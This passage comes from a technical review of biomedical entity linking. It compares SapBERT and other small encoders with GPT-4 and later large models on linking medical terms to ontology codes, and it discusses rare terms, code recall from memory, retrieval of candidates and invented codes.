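When they left out this selection, accuracy on a set of mentions from Reddit fell from 67.2% to 52.3%. The pairs in the selected triplets go into the loss, the quantity that training makes as small as possible:

$$\mathcal{L} = \frac{1}{|B|}\sum_{i \in B}\left[\frac{1}{\alpha}\log\Big(1+\sum_{n \in N_i} e^{\alpha(S_{in}-\epsilon)}\Big) + \frac{1}{\beta}\log\Big(1+\sum_{p \in P_i} e^{-\beta(S_{ip}-\epsilon)}\Big)\right]$$

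Here $B$ is the batch of names and $S_{ij}$ is the cosine similarity between names $i$ and $j$. $N_i$ contains the selected names of other concepts, and $P_i$ contains the selected synonyms of name $i$. The $N_i$ term grows when a name from another concept is too similar to name $i$, so reducing it pushes different concepts apart. The $P_i$ term grows when a synonym is not similar enough, so reducing it pulls the names of one concept together. The offset $\epsilon$, set to 0.5, is the similarity around which the penalties change, and $\alpha = 2$ and $\beta = 50$ control how sharply they change. Because of the exponentials, the worst pairs in each sum receive the largest corrections.

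Suppose "HCQ" starts with a similarity of 0.3 to its synonym, "hydroxychloroquine", and 0.7 to a wrong name, an unrelated abbreviation. The loss terms are then 0.20 for the synonym and 0.46 for the wrong name. If training raises the similarity to the synonym to 0.8 and lowers the similarity to the wrong name to 0.2, the synonym's term falls to almost zero and the wrong name's term falls to 0.22.

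The table shows top-1 accuracy in percent before and after this training. COMETA contains mentions from Reddit, and AskAPatient contains patients' descriptions of side effects. The last column shows accuracy after further fine-tuning on each dataset's own labels.

| Dataset | BERT | BERT + synonyms | PubMedBERT | PubMedBERT + synonyms | PubMedBERT + synonyms + labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NCBI-Disease | 67.6 | 91.6 | 77.8 | 92.0 | 92.3 |
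| BC5CDR, diseases | 81.4 | 92.7 | 89.0 | 93.5 | 93.2 |
| BC5CDR, chemicals | 79.8 | 96.1 | 93.0 | 96.5 | 96.5 |
| MedMentions | 39.6 | 52.5 | 43.9 | 50.8 | 50.4 |
| COMETA | 40.4 | 59.5 | 46.8 | 65.9 | 75.1 |
| AskAPatient | 38.2 | 68.4 | 42.5 | 70.5 | 89.0 |

Before the synonym training, PubMedBERT outperforms plain BERT by 10 points on NCBI-Disease and 13 on chemicals. Afterwards, plain BERT is within a point of PubMedBERT on the first three datasets and ahead on MedMentions. Pretraining on biomedical papers evidently adds little to linking in scientific text once a model has learned the synonyms from UMLS.

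Training SapBERT on each dataset's own labels adds almost nothing to its scores on the four scientific datasets, so its high scores on NCBI-Disease and BC5CDR don't depend on learning annotation conventions. The same training adds 9 and 19 points on the two sets of patients' posts, where patients describe symptoms in ways that no medical vocabulary lists.

The column for plain BERT is the most useful for judging GPT-4. Plain BERT had no special training in medicine, synonyms or linking, yet with a vocabulary to search it linked 67.6% of the mentions in NCBI-Disease, while GPT-4 linked 59.4% from memory. On COMETA, plain BERT scored 40.4% and GPT-4 scored 40.3%. The figures come from different papers and are only roughly comparable, but plain BERT is unlikely to know more medicine than GPT-4.

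Synonym training still produced a strong system in 2025. Peña Gnecco, Serrano and colleagues (2025) achieved the highest top-1 accuracy, 0.70, in that year's BioNNE-L competition on linking to UMLS, as described in *Hybrid Re-ranking for Biomedical Entity Linking using SapBERT Embeddings*. They used SapBERT without further tuning and combined its similarity scores with two measures of how alike the strings are.

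### Phenotypes from memory and from a list

In *An evaluation of GPT models for phenotype concept recognition*, Groza, Caufield and colleagues (2024) tested GPT-4 on finding the phenotypes in a text and giving each one its code from the Human Phenotype Ontology, which has more than 16,500 terms. A phenotype here is an abnormal sign or trait, such as a tremor or an extra finger. The task combines named entity recognition with linking, and they tested GPT-4 with and without a list of codes.

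One corpus has 228 PubMed abstracts, and the other has 454 short notes from physical examinations, such as "ABDOMEN: Small umbilical hernia. Mild distention. Soft." The scoring program compared only the codes and ignored where each mention begins and ends.

Some prompts contained only instructions. Another began with a list of names and codes, for example "Hypospadias // HP:0000047", and asked the model to use it. Groza and colleagues call this in-context learning, but the list contained no solved examples. It contained exactly the concepts that occur in the test corpus, 497 for the abstracts and 358 for the examination notes, or about 3% and 2% of the ontology. The researchers had tried to include the whole ontology, but it was too long for the models' input.

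| System | Abstracts: precision | Recall | F1 | Exam notes: precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, instructions only | 0.32 | 0.23 | 0.27 | 0.43 | 0.46 | 0.44 |
| GPT-4 with the list | 0.73 | 0.30 | 0.43 | 0.77 | 0.64 | 0.70 |
| Doc2HPO | 0.81 | 0.50 | 0.62 | 0.84 | 0.29 | 0.43 |
| PhenoTagger | 0.77 | 0.68 | 0.72 | 0.74 | 0.52 | 0.61 |

PhenoTagger combines a dictionary of the ontology's terms with a tagger built on BioBERT, while Doc2HPO relies on a dictionary. On the abstracts, Doc2HPO scored more than twice as high as GPT-4 prompted with instructions only. On the examination notes, the two scored about the same.

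The list more than doubled GPT-4's precision on the abstracts, from 0.32 to 0.73, which is close to PhenoTagger's. The list supplied the codes and also revealed which concepts the annotators had marked somewhere in the corpus, and either could explain the improvement. Groza and colleagues had expected GPT-4 to invent codes when it had no list, but report that this was not a real concern. Its false positives may therefore have been genuine codes attached to the wrong phrases, or phrases that the annotators had chosen to leave out. The scores don't distinguish between these errors. Splitting the job into two prompts, one to find the phenotypes and one to match them to the ontology, lowered F1 on the abstracts to 0.17 at best.

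Recall on the abstracts improved much less, from 0.23 to 0.30, partly because the program counted every occurrence of a concept. When it counted each code only once per abstract, GPT-4's recall with the list was 0.47. The examination notes average just 56 characters, so concepts rarely repeat, and GPT-4 with the list scored 0.70 on them, compared with 0.61 for PhenoTagger.

GPT-4's win over PhenoTagger needs a large qualification, because PhenoTagger searched the whole ontology while GPT-4 had a list of 358 concepts, each correct for at least one note. Groza and colleagues accept this and conclude that GPT-4 surpasses the earlier tools only where people know in advance which terms to expect, as they might within one medical specialty. The experiment also shows how strongly GPT-4's score depends on the information in the prompt. Adding a list of names and codes raised its F1 by 16 points on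 one corpus and 26 on the other.

### A large model chooses from retrieved candidates

A fairer way to give a large model the vocabulary is through a retrieved list of candidates. In 2023, Wang and colleagues built a system that does this. An embedding model turns each vocabulary entry into two vectors, one for its name alone and one for its name with its description. The system retrieves the entries closest to the mention and gives them to GPT-4, along with their descriptions and the abstract containing the mention. GPT-4 then picks one candidate or answers "None". No part of the system was trained on the task's labels.

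The researchers compared it with BERN2, which combines BERT models with hand-written rules, on BC5CDR.

| System | Diseases, accuracy | Chemicals, accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| BERN2 | 93.9% | 96.6% |
| Retrieval, then GPT-4 | 90.1% | 94.7% |
| Retrieval, then GPT-3.5 | 84.0% | 91.2% |
| Retrieval, then LLaMA 65B | 72.6% | 72.8% |

In Tao and Liu's list, GPT-4 without candidates scores 66.3% on BC5CDR as a whole. Providing candidates therefore seems to raise its score by roughly 25 points, although the scores with and without candidates come from different experiments. With candidates, GPT-4 still trails BERN2 by 2 to 4 points. Candidates alone do not guarantee a good result, since LLaMA scored poorly with them, though the LLaMA model tested was compressed to 4-bit weights.

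In this system, the vocabulary supplies the codes and descriptions, the retriever finds similar names, and GPT-4 chooses among them. GPT-4 also has to make up for missing synonyms, because Wang and colleagues used no synonym or abbreviation dictionaries. It did worst on unusual abbreviations. It linked "VT", which meant ventricular tachycardia (a fast heart rhythm), to venous thromboembolism, and it found no match for "MR", meaning a leaking mitral valve. Other errors look like differences of convention. For "HIT II", the annotators chose the broad entry for thrombocytopenia (a shortage of platelets), while GPT-4 chose heparin-induced thrombocytopenia type II, which is what the abbreviation stands for.

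On rare diseases the large model won clearly. The task here was to match entries in OMIM, the catalogue of inherited conditions, to entries in the Orphanet Rare Disease Ontology. GPT-4 with candidates reached an F1 of 0.88 on the 3,721 test pairs, against 0.64 for BERTMap, a BERT-based system for matching vocabularies. Wang and colleagues then varied the information in the prompt:

| Information given to GPT-4 | Precision | Recall | F1 |
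|---|---|---|---|
| Names only | 0.783 | 0.629 | 0.698 |
| Names and one solved example | 0.871 | 0.708 | 0.781 |
| Names and OMIM descriptions | 0.860 | 0.773 | 0.814 |
| Names and Orphanet descriptions | 0.856 | 0.792 | 0.823 |
| Names and both sets of descriptions | 0.906 | 0.859 | 0.882 |

Removing the descriptions cut GPT-4's F1 from 0.88 to 0.70 and its lead over BERTMap from 24 points to about 6, so about three quarters of its advantage depends on the catalogues' descriptions. A typical hard pair is "neurodevelopmental disorder with microcephaly and gray sclerae" in OMIM and "severe growth deficiency-strabismus-extensive dermal melanocytosis-intellectual disability syndrome" in Orphanet. The names have almost nothing in common, but with the descriptions in the prompt, GPT-4 matched the two, citing shared features such as a small head and blue-grey whites of the eyes. Someone with no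 special knowledge of rare diseases could do much the same by reading both entries carefully.

A small model can also do well at retrieval, the other half of concept linking. When the system used names and descriptions, SapBERT placed the right entry among its top ten for 87.3% of the rare diseases, compared with 90.8% for OpenAI's commercial embedding model and 26.8% for LLaMA's vectors. LLaMA is hundreds of times larger than SapBERT, but it was not trained to place similar meanings close together.

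Later work confirms that an untuned large model can improve on a small linker. Ye and Mitchell (2025), in *LLM as Entity Disambiguator for Biomedical Entity-Linking*, used one to choose among the candidates of existing systems. Without fine-tuning, this raised accuracy by up to 16 points over previous methods. The gains were especially large for systems that, like SapBERT, compare a mention with stored names. SapBERT does not use the sentence around a mention, so it cannot distinguish between the meanings of an ambiguous abbreviation. Here too, the large model only chose among the existing linker's candidates, and the codes came from the vocabulary.

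### The same candidates for every model

*BeLink* (Shlyk, Montanelli and Hunter, 2026) comes closest to a controlled comparison. For each mention, a general model with 14 billion parameters suggested a standard scientific name. SapBERT then used both the mention and the suggestion to retrieve the 20 nearest names in the vocabulary. Several models chose from the same candidates: a fine-tuned PubMedBERT (now called BiomedBERT), an untuned GPT-4o, and BeLink's own re-rankers, which are Qwen3 models fine-tuned to answer with the letter of one option.

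Garda and Leser (2026) compared their own linker with these systems on test sets that leave out repeated mentions and mentions that also occur in the training data. This makes the test harder, so the scores are lower than in the earlier tables. The table gives top-1 accuracy in percent.

| Dataset | Nearest name, no re-ranking | PubMedBERT, fine-tuned | GPT-4o, untuned | BeLink 8B, fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
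| NCBI-Disease | 70.0 | 71.9 | 71.0 | 73.4 |
| BC5CDR, diseases | 73.8 | 75.3 | 73.6 | 76.6 |
| BC5CDR, chemicals | 90.3 | 91.6 | 92.5 | 93.5 |
| NLM-Chem, chemicals | 74.4 | 74.2 | 77.3 | 77.4 |
| GNormPlus, genes | 59.5 | 78.0 | 81.4 | 81.5 |
| NLM-Gene, genes | 27.3 | 44.1 | 47.0 | 51.6 |
| Linnaeus, species | 77.2 | 89.9 | 89.4 | 90.0 |
| S800, species | 65.4 | 75.7 | 71.8 | 73.9 |
| Average | 67.2 | 75.1 | 75.5 | 77.2 |

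When given the same candidates, fine-tuned PubMedBERT and untuned GPT-4o differ by 0.4 points on average. PubMedBERT is slightly ahead on diseases and species, and GPT-4o on chemicals and genes. On NCBI-Disease, they differ by about one point, whereas SapBERT led GPT-4 by 33 points when only SapBERT had the vocabulary. The two comparisons use different models and test sets, so subtracting one figure from the other would not be valid. Still, access to the vocabulary clearly accounts for most of the gap when a large model links concepts from memory.

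The candidates came partly from the 14-billion-parameter model, so the PubMedBERT column does not show what an encoder could do alone. Under this scoring, every system also had to name a concept, even when the right one was missing from the list. When the systems were allowed to answer that no candidate fit, PubMedBERT's average fell to 70.4% and GPT-4o's stayed at 75.5%. Shlyk and colleagues attribute such drops to poorly calibrated scores, since a re-ranker like PubMedBERT rejects all candidates only when its best score is below a fixed threshold.

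Labelled training data still helped, as the fine-tuned 8-billion-parameter model beat GPT-4o on all eight datasets, by an average of 1.7 points. It processed about 17 mentions per second, compared with 1.3 for GPT-4o and 67 for PubMedBERT.

### Names, context and conventions

Garda and Leser's experiments give the most direct evidence that large models have terminological knowledge of their own. They test BioSyn, an older small linker, both alone and with help from GPT-4o. In the assisted version, GPT-4o writes synonyms, a definition and other information for each mention, and BioSyn searches the vocabulary using both the mention and this text. GPT-4o can also make the final choice among ten candidates. Garda and Leser's own system, BELXTR, is a fine-tuned encoder.

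| Dataset | BioSyn | BioSyn + GPT-4o's text | BioSyn + GPT-4o's text and choice | BELXTR | BELXTR + GPT-4o's choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NCBI-Disease | 71.4 | 74.8 | 76.2 | 73.9 | 75.4 |
| BC5CDR, diseases | 74.7 | 76.7 | 79.3 | 76.1 | 78.8 |
| BC5CDR, chemicals | 82.0 | 94.0 | 92.7 | 89.0 | 91.2 |
| NLM-Chem, chemicals | 70.9 | 77.6 | 82.6 | 70.2 | 80.2 |
| GNormPlus, genes | 69.2 | 78.7 | 85.3 | 81.7 | 87.2 |
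| NLM-Gene, genes | 33.8 | 39.1 | 69.2 | 78.7 | 76.0 |
| Linnaeus, species | 69.1 | 83.4 | 91.2 | 59.6 | 70.2 |
| S800, species | 61.6 | 76.1 | 75.0 | 85.9 | 81.7 |

Text generated by GPT-4o raised BioSyn's accuracy on BC5CDR chemicals from 82% to 94%. Chemicals have many names, and GPT-4o could supply the standard ones for mentions that BioSyn had not learned to recognise. The large model provides much of the knowledge of the terms, the vocabulary provides the codes, and the small model links the two. A large model may therefore be able to identify the chemical a writer means even when it cannot produce the chemical's code.

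Genes reverse the ranking on one dataset. On NLM-Gene, BELXTR alone scored 78.7%, and the best pipeline with BioSyn and GPT-4o scored 69.2%. Different species often share a gene name, and the vocabulary has a separate entry for each species. Many gene names also differ by only a character or two. Most encoders compress a whole name into a single vector, which can blur the difference between "α2-microglobulin" and "β2-microglobulin". BELXTR keeps one vector per token and averages the best match for each token of the mention:

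$$\text{score}(m, s) = \frac{1}{|m|}\sum_{i \in m}\max_{j \in s}\; q_i \cdot d_j$$

Here $q_i$ is the vector of token $i$ in the mention, and $d_j$ is the vector of token $j$ in the vocabulary name. The mention's vectors depend on its context, and BELXTR uses as much of that context as its encoder allows.

GPT-4o received only the sentence containing the mention, but the species is often named elsewhere in the abstract. Without the species, GPT-4o sometimes gave no answer or picked a common one such as human or mouse. When GPT-4o re-ranked BELXTR's candidates, accuracy on NLM-Gene fell from 78.7% to 76.0%. The small model's lead here is thus due partly to its design and partly to the extra text it received, neither of which reflects greater knowledge of genes. Garda and Leser note that a wider context, a better prompt or a newer model than GPT-4o might change the result. BELXTR alone scored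 below the best BioSyn pipeline with GPT-4o on six of the eight datasets.

Tao and Liu's own system, PILOT, achieves high accuracy using only small models. An untuned Qwen3 model with 4 billion parameters rewrites each mention as a standard name and as a broader category. SapBERT, fine-tuned on the dataset, uses both to retrieve 50 candidates. PILOT then ranks the candidates using two scores. One measures the similarity of the names, and the other comes from a fine-tuned Qwen3 re-ranker with 0.6 or 4 billion parameters, which reads the mention in context along with each candidate's synonyms and its neighbours in the vocabulary.

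| System | NCBI-Disease | BC5CDR | COMETA | MedMentions (21 types) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, no candidates | 59.4 | 66.3 | 40.3 | – |
| DeepSeek-R1, no candidates | 62.6 | 71.4 | 37.6 | – |
| SapBERT, fine-tuned | 92.3 | 88.6 | 75.1 | 50.3 |
| LLM4BioEL | 93.8 | 92.4 | 84.8 | – |
| PILOT | 93.4 | 95.8 | 88.0 | 74.9 |

LLM4BioEL is a prompted model with 70 billion parameters that receives retrieved candidates and up to 80 solved examples, and can output only names in the vocabulary. It beats SapBERT on all three datasets where both have results. Without candidates, DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model from January 2025, does little better than GPT-4, so step-by-step reasoning evidently cannot replace access to the vocabulary.

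Tao and Liu also removed parts of PILOT to see what each contributes. Removing the standard names from the untuned Qwen3 model lowered average accuracy over five datasets by only 0.7 points. SapBERT's synonym training and the vocabulary already cover most of what those names add. Removing the re-ranker that reads the context lowered accuracy by 1.5 points on NCBI-Disease but by 16.9 on MedMentions.

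They suspect that annotation conventions explain much of the 16.9 points. When the vocabulary has no exact entry for a mention, annotators choose the closest one, and the re-ranker can learn their habits from the training labels. But the re-ranker also uses the sentence and the candidates' neighbours in the vocabulary, and the experiment removes all three sources of information at once. Conventions plausibly explain some of the difference, but how much is unknown.

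*SynCABEL* (Remaki, Gérardin and colleagues, 2026) reports results on the same part of MedMentions that suggest context and labels matter more than model size. SapBERT without task labels scored 51.1%. ArboEL, an encoder system that reads the context and learns from the labels, scored 74.5%. Llama 3 with 8 billion parameters, fine-tuned on the same labels to generate the concept's name, scored 69.0%.

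The Llama model sometimes wrote names that do not exist in the vocabulary. Remaki and colleagues then restricted its output, so that at each step it could choose only tokens that continue a valid name for the mention's broad type, such as disorders. With the same weights, accuracy rose to 74.4%, level with ArboEL. The restriction added 11 and 7 points on two French datasets and 4 on a Spanish one. Even a fine-tuned model therefore benefits from access to the vocabulary, but these gains are smaller than the 25 points or so that providing candidates seems to add to GPT-4's accuracy on BC5CDR, probably because fine-tuning had already taught the model many of the vocabulary's names.

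## Tests of rare terms and identifiers

Most biomedical terms are rare in print, and their codes are much rarer. According to the long-tail explanation, general models do badly on specialised tasks because their training text contains too few examples of these terms and codes. Concept linking without a vocabulary tests this well because the model must produce a code such as HP:0001337 from memory.

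### A few common terms and thousands of rare ones

The Human Phenotype Ontology comes with a list of annotations, each linking a disease to one of its signs. Hier, Do and Obafemi-Ajayi (2024), in *When Less Is Not More*, counted 268,776 annotations covering 12,655 diseases. The three most frequent terms were "global developmental delay", "seizure" and "intellectual disability". About 7,100 terms don't appear in the list at all. The 11,225 that do appear roughly follow a power law:

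$$f(r) \propto r^{-1.4}$$

Here $f(r)$ is the number of annotations for the term at rank $r$. A term ten times further down the ranking therefore has about 1/25 as many annotations. Ordinary words follow a similar pattern, known as Zipf's law.

The researchers gave GPT-4o the official name of each of the 11,225 terms and asked for its code. The task didn't require recognising synonyms or interpreting context, yet GPT-4o got only 13.1% right. They also split the terms into eight equal groups by frequency. Accuracy was highest in the most frequent group and below 20% in the third most frequent group and all rarer ones. One-word names were easier than longer ones, but only in the two most frequent groups.

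### The name and the code

A frequent term could be easier because the model's training data contains more text about the sign, or because the identifier appears there more often. Do, Hier and Obafemi-Ajayi (2024), in *Mapping Biomedical Ontology Terms to IDs*, separated these explanations by counting both names and identifiers in PubMed Central, an archive of full-text papers. They asked GPT-4 for four kinds of identifier. Two are for proteins: the accession number in the UniProt database, such as P04637 for the protein p53, and the gene symbol that researchers use in print, such as TP53.

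| Given | Asked for | Items | Correct | Mean count of the name | Mean count of the identifier |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sign or symptom | Human Phenotype Ontology code | 18,800 | 8% | 22,255 | 1 |
| Part of a cell | Gene Ontology code | 1,839 | 33% | 72,887 | 17 |
| Protein | UniProt accession number | 3,979 | 46% | 19,016 | 29 |
| Protein | Gene symbol | 3,974 | 95% | 19,026 | 11,366 |

The paper's summary gives 67% and 53% for the two middle rows, but its counts of correct answers work out to 33% and 46%.

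The names of signs are about as common as the names of proteins, so name frequency cannot explain the difference between 8% and 95%. Within each of the first three rows, accuracy correlates with the count of the identifier at 0.31 to 0.33, and with the count of the name at only 0.03 to 0.14. Even the higher correlations are modest, but linear correlation is a poor measure when a few codes have high counts and most have almost none, so a threshold gives a clearer picture. GPT-4 got 31% of the phenotype codes right when they occurred at least twice in the archive. The paper's figures imply that it got about 3% of the rarer codes right.

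The archive is only a stand-in for GPT-4's undisclosed training text. A code that never appears in a paper may still appear on a website.

### Identifiers that resemble their names

Gene symbols are common and easy to connect with their names. NEFL stands for "neurofilament light chain", and anyone who knows the convention could guess some symbols without having seen them. HP:0001337 is the identifier for tremor, but its digits have no connection with the term. Do and colleagues call gene symbols lexicalised, meaning they have come to work like words.

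Among gene symbols, GPT-4's accuracy did not depend on frequency. This fits the lexicalisation account, but a simpler explanation is that even the rarest groups of symbols averaged more than 100 appearances, which may be enough for a model to learn them. Gene symbols are both far more common than the other identifiers and far more like the names they stand for, so the comparison cannot show how much each property contributes to accuracy.

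In *From Memorization to Generalization*, Pericharla, Hier and Obafemi-Ajayi (2025) looked for lexicalisation inside Llama 3.1, with 8 billion parameters, by measuring the cosine similarity between the vectors it computes for a name and for its identifier. For proteins, the similarity averaged 0.54 with the right gene symbol and 0.48 with the wrong ones. The difference is small, and some of it may come from shared characters, as in "p53" and "TP53", but the vectors do contain some information that connects a protein with its symbol. For the two ontologies, right and wrong codes were equally similar to the name, so this test found no information that connects a term such as tremor with its code.

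The same researchers also asked the questions in reverse, giving an identifier and asking for the name. GPT-4o's accuracy fell from 8.8% to 0.2% for the phenotype ontology, from 35.6% to 18.4% for the Gene Ontology, and from 95.3% to 59.7% for genes. They suggest that papers usually put the name before the identifier, so training a model to predict the next token gives it few examples of the reverse order. Strict scoring may account for part of the drop, because a protein can have several names and only one counted as correct.

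### Nine possible predictors

Hier, Platt and Obafemi-Ajayi (2025), in *Predicting Failures of LLMs to Link Biomedical Ontology Terms to Identifiers*, tested a wider set of causes on GPT-4o and on Llama 3.1 with 405 billion parameters. They used nearly every term in the phenotype ontology and 4,023 cell-component terms from the Gene Ontology. For each term they recorded nine features:

- how often the name appears in PubMed Central
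- how often the code appears there
- whether anyone has used the term to annotate a disease or protein
- how many such annotations it has
- the length of the name
- whether the code's digits begin with 000
- how varied the characters in the code are
- whether the term has any narrower terms below it
- how deep it lies in the hierarchy

They then fitted a logistic regression, which estimates the probability of a correct answer from a weighted sum of the features:

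$$P(\text{correct}) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(b_0 + b_1x_1 + \dots + b_9x_9)}}$$

Measures of how much people use a term and its code had the largest weights overall, while name length and position in the hierarchy mattered little. In about 95% of pairs made up of one phenotype term the model got right and one it got wrong, the regression gives the first a higher probability of being right.

The models correctly linked only 0.3% of the phenotype terms that nobody has used and 0.4% of the unused cell-component terms. Unused terms make up 40% of the phenotype ontology and 54% of the cell-component terms. Hier and colleagues call these regions "ontology deserts". The unused terms also explain why GPT-4o scored 17.8% on cell components here but 35.6% in the other study, which drew on a pool of 1,839 terms, about the number in use.

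Unexpectedly, phenotype codes that begin with 000, such as the one for tremor, were easier to recall even after the regression controlled for usage. The researchers suspect this is because the tokeniser splits each code into short groups of digits, so a familiar first group leaves fewer digits to recall. Another possibility is that low numbers went to the first concepts entered in the ontology, which have had longer to spread through the literature. The effect was negligible in the Gene Ontology.

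### An independent test

The studies described so far share several researchers and use much the same data. Bombieri, Fiorini and colleagues (2026) independently reached a similar result in *Do LLMs Dream of Ontologies?*, although the models they tested date from 2023 and 2024. They used the Gene Ontology, the anatomy ontology Uberon, the disease classification ICD-10 and the general-knowledge database Wikidata.

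| Vocabulary | Concepts tested | GPT-3.5, correct | GPT-4, correct | Share of GPT-4's errors that are invented codes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ICD-10 | 11,494 | 24.9% | 37.5% | 30.2% |
| Gene Ontology | 42,854 | 6.1% | 12.7% | 7.6% |
| Uberon | 15,543 | 0.4% | 1.3% | 15.9% |
| Wikidata | 30,000 | 0.3% | 0.7% | 15.1% |

GPT-4 scored lowest on the only non-biomedical vocabulary, which comes from a general database. A lack of knowledge about the database's subjects is very unlikely to explain a score that low, so a low score on this kind of test is weak evidence of missing domain knowledge.

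To estimate exposure, the researchers searched Google for pages containing both the name and code of each concept. They sorted the concepts into 50 groups by the number of pages and compared this ranking with accuracy. For GPT-4, the rank correlation was 0.98 on the Gene Ontology and 0.92 on ICD-10. These correlations are much higher than the 0.3 that Do and colleagues found, partly because averaging over groups removes most of the variation between individual terms. GPT-4 made no mistakes on some of the groups with the most common Gene Ontology codes.

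Pythia, an open model with 12 billion parameters, allows a more direct check because its developers disclosed its training sources, which include PubMed. Of the 15,543 Uberon codes, 15,494 do not occur in PubMed, and Pythia got none of the Uberon questions right.

GPT-4's wrong answers on the Gene Ontology were often close in meaning to the correct terms. The researchers compared the name in the question with the name belonging to the code in the model's answer, and divided the number of shared words by the number of distinct words across the two. "Heart valve morphogenesis" and "heart trabecula morphogenesis" share two of four distinct words, so they score 0.5. GPT-4's wrong answers averaged 0.34 and Pythia's averaged 0.15. In many cases, GPT-4 seems to have learned roughly which codes belong to a topic without learning which code belongs to which concept.

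Asking a model only once underestimates what it has stored. In *Latent Knowledge as a Predictor of Fact Acquisition*, Hier and Obafemi-Ajayi (2026) asked the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 for 800 phenotype codes. Its most probable answer was right for 2.8% of them. They then sampled 50 answers per term from the model's output probabilities and counted a code as latent knowledge if the correct code appeared at least once. Their learning curves imply that roughly 8% of the terms met this criterion.

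### Models of 2026

*Profiling Hallucinations in Frontier LLMs for Entity Linking to Medical Ontologies* (Born, Kambhatla and colleagues, 2026) tested GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.6 on linking mentions of medical concepts in hospital discharge summaries to codes in SNOMED CT, a clinical terminology with over 350,000 concepts. These models are much newer than GPT-4, though later models now outperform them. In one test, the researchers gave the models the position of every mention and asked only for the codes.

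| Model | Correct code | Code that does not exist |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 29.8% | 14.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 38.8% | 19.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 45.3% | 13.6% |

These scores are a poor measure of progress since GPT-4, because discharge summaries repeat common conditions, while the earlier tests gave every term equal weight. The researchers also work for a company that sells a competing product, which they used to relabel the test set. The models received each position as a character count, which they handle badly, so some errors may come from reading the wrong words. Even so, large models in 2026 clearly still invented codes.

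Born and colleagues also found a correlation of only −0.04 between how common a concept is, as estimated from 100,000 discharge summaries, and how often the models invented a code for it. This seems to contradict the long-tail explanation, but the test did not measure how often each code appears in public text, which is the frequency that matters. Discharge summaries show how common a condition is among patients, and the earlier studies had already found that the frequency of a name hardly predicts success. The test also left out errors in which the model gave a real code for the wrong concept.

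The models were as likely to invent a code for rare wording, such as a misspelling or a one-off abbreviation, as for a common phrase. If they had failed because they did not understand the mention, they should have invented codes more often when the wording was rare.

### Supplying the codes

The obvious remedy is to let the model look up the codes. *OntologyAligner* (Song, Xu and colleagues, 2026) tested this on the Human Phenotype Ontology with models from the summer of 2026. A retriever found 20 candidate concepts for each phrase, and a large model ranked them after reading their names, synonyms and definitions. On a sample of 2,100 phrases, GPT-5.6 chose the right concept 87.7% of the time, Claude Opus 5 88.6%, and two versions of DeepSeek V4 87.5% and 87.2%.

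GPT-4o got 8.8% of this ontology's codes right from memory. Part of the difference between that and the retrieval system's accuracy comes from newer models and easier phrases, but much of it comes from the retriever. On the full set of 13,390 phrases, the retriever's first choice was right 82.6% of the time, and the complete system reached 86.8%. The large model therefore added 4.2 percentage points by choosing between similar concepts. The system was almost perfect when the phrase exactly matched a name in the ontology, but only 58% accurate when the two had no words in common, so providing a list of codes does not solve the phrases that most require understanding.

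Even with retrieval, a model can evidently assign a valid code that is wrong. Born and colleagues gave their models five candidates per mention, which almost eliminated invented codes but had an unclear effect on accuracy. For GPT-5.2, the character-level overlap between predicted and correct annotations rose from 5% to 12%, while F1 fell from 0.55 to 0.19.

*Understanding the Limits of Agentic ICD Coding* (Yock, Cao and colleagues, 2026) tested models on assigning every billing code that a discharge summary calls for. In some runs, the models had tools for searching the official code index, tables and guidelines. The scores below are micro-F1. "Rare" codes occur at most 100 times in the dataset's training portion, and "common" codes occur more than 1,000 times.

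| Model | Rare, no tools | Rare, with tools | Common, no tools | Common, with tools |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.182 | 0.354 | 0.498 | 0.577 |
| Qwen 3.5 Plus | 0.153 | 0.281 | 0.566 | 0.546 |
| GLM-5 Turbo | 0.134 | 0.304 | 0.513 | 0.554 |

The tools roughly doubled scores on rare codes but changed scores on common codes much less, as the long-tail explanation predicts. However, the tools also supplied coding rules, so the gain does not come from the codes alone.

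The fine-tuned encoder in this study, PLM-ICD, also did poorly on rare codes. It scored 0.656 on common codes, higher than any large model, but only 0.227 on rare ones. An encoder that learns codes from labelled notes needs examples of each code, just as a large model does. Small linkers such as SapBERT avoid this problem because they look up the code in a table. CodeSeeker, a system that runs Claude Opus 4.6 through a fixed series of lookup steps, scored 0.560 on rare codes and 0.607 on common ones, so rarity had little effect on its score.

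Codes for injuries and their causes are an exception to the pattern, because the tools helped Opus most with the common ones, raising its score from 0.050 to 0.280. Coding guidelines require companion codes for details such as where an accident happened, and models without the tools rarely included them. These codes are common in the data, so rarity does not explain the omissions, which a coder who hadn't read the guidelines might also make.

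Many developers no longer rely on a model's memory for codes. To build *Synthetic Hospital* (2026), a dataset of artificial patient records, its developers discarded every SNOMED code that their language model proposed and looked the concept up by name. The journal version of *From memorization to generalization* describes retrieval as the emerging standard, ahead of fine-tuning on pairs of names and codes.

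### What a failed recall test measures

A model that cannot produce an arbitrary code may still understand the concept. The best evidence comes from two tests that gave GPT-4 nearly the same list of protein names. It produced 95% of the gene symbols but only 46% of the accession numbers. Its knowledge of the proteins was the same in both tests, so the 49-point difference must come from the identifiers. By the same reasoning, GPT-4's score of 8% on phenotype codes does not mean that it is unfamiliar with the other 92% of the signs of disease.

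The argument is limited because little is written about the rarest concepts and their codes are rarely printed, so large models could have learned neither. *A systematic assessment of large language models’ knowledge of rare diseases* tested the concepts directly by having models list the signs of genetic diseases. The researchers then checked 130 suspicious answers by hand, each involving a part of the body that the reference database, Orphanet, does not mention for the disease. Published case reports supported 42.3% of these answers, the OMIM catalogue already contained another 27.0%, and the remaining 30.7% were invalid. Large models can thus give many correct facts about rare diseases, including some missing from a standard reference, but they also make things up.

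The long-tail explanation therefore accounts well for failures to recall codes, but it is harder to apply to named entity recognition, which does not require a model to produce codes.

### Words that the tokeniser breaks up

Rare vocabulary could also hurt a model earlier, when the tokeniser splits the text into pieces using a fixed list of words and word fragments. Developers build this list by starting with single characters and repeatedly adding the combinations that best fit a body of text, until the list reaches a set size, about 30,000 for BERT.

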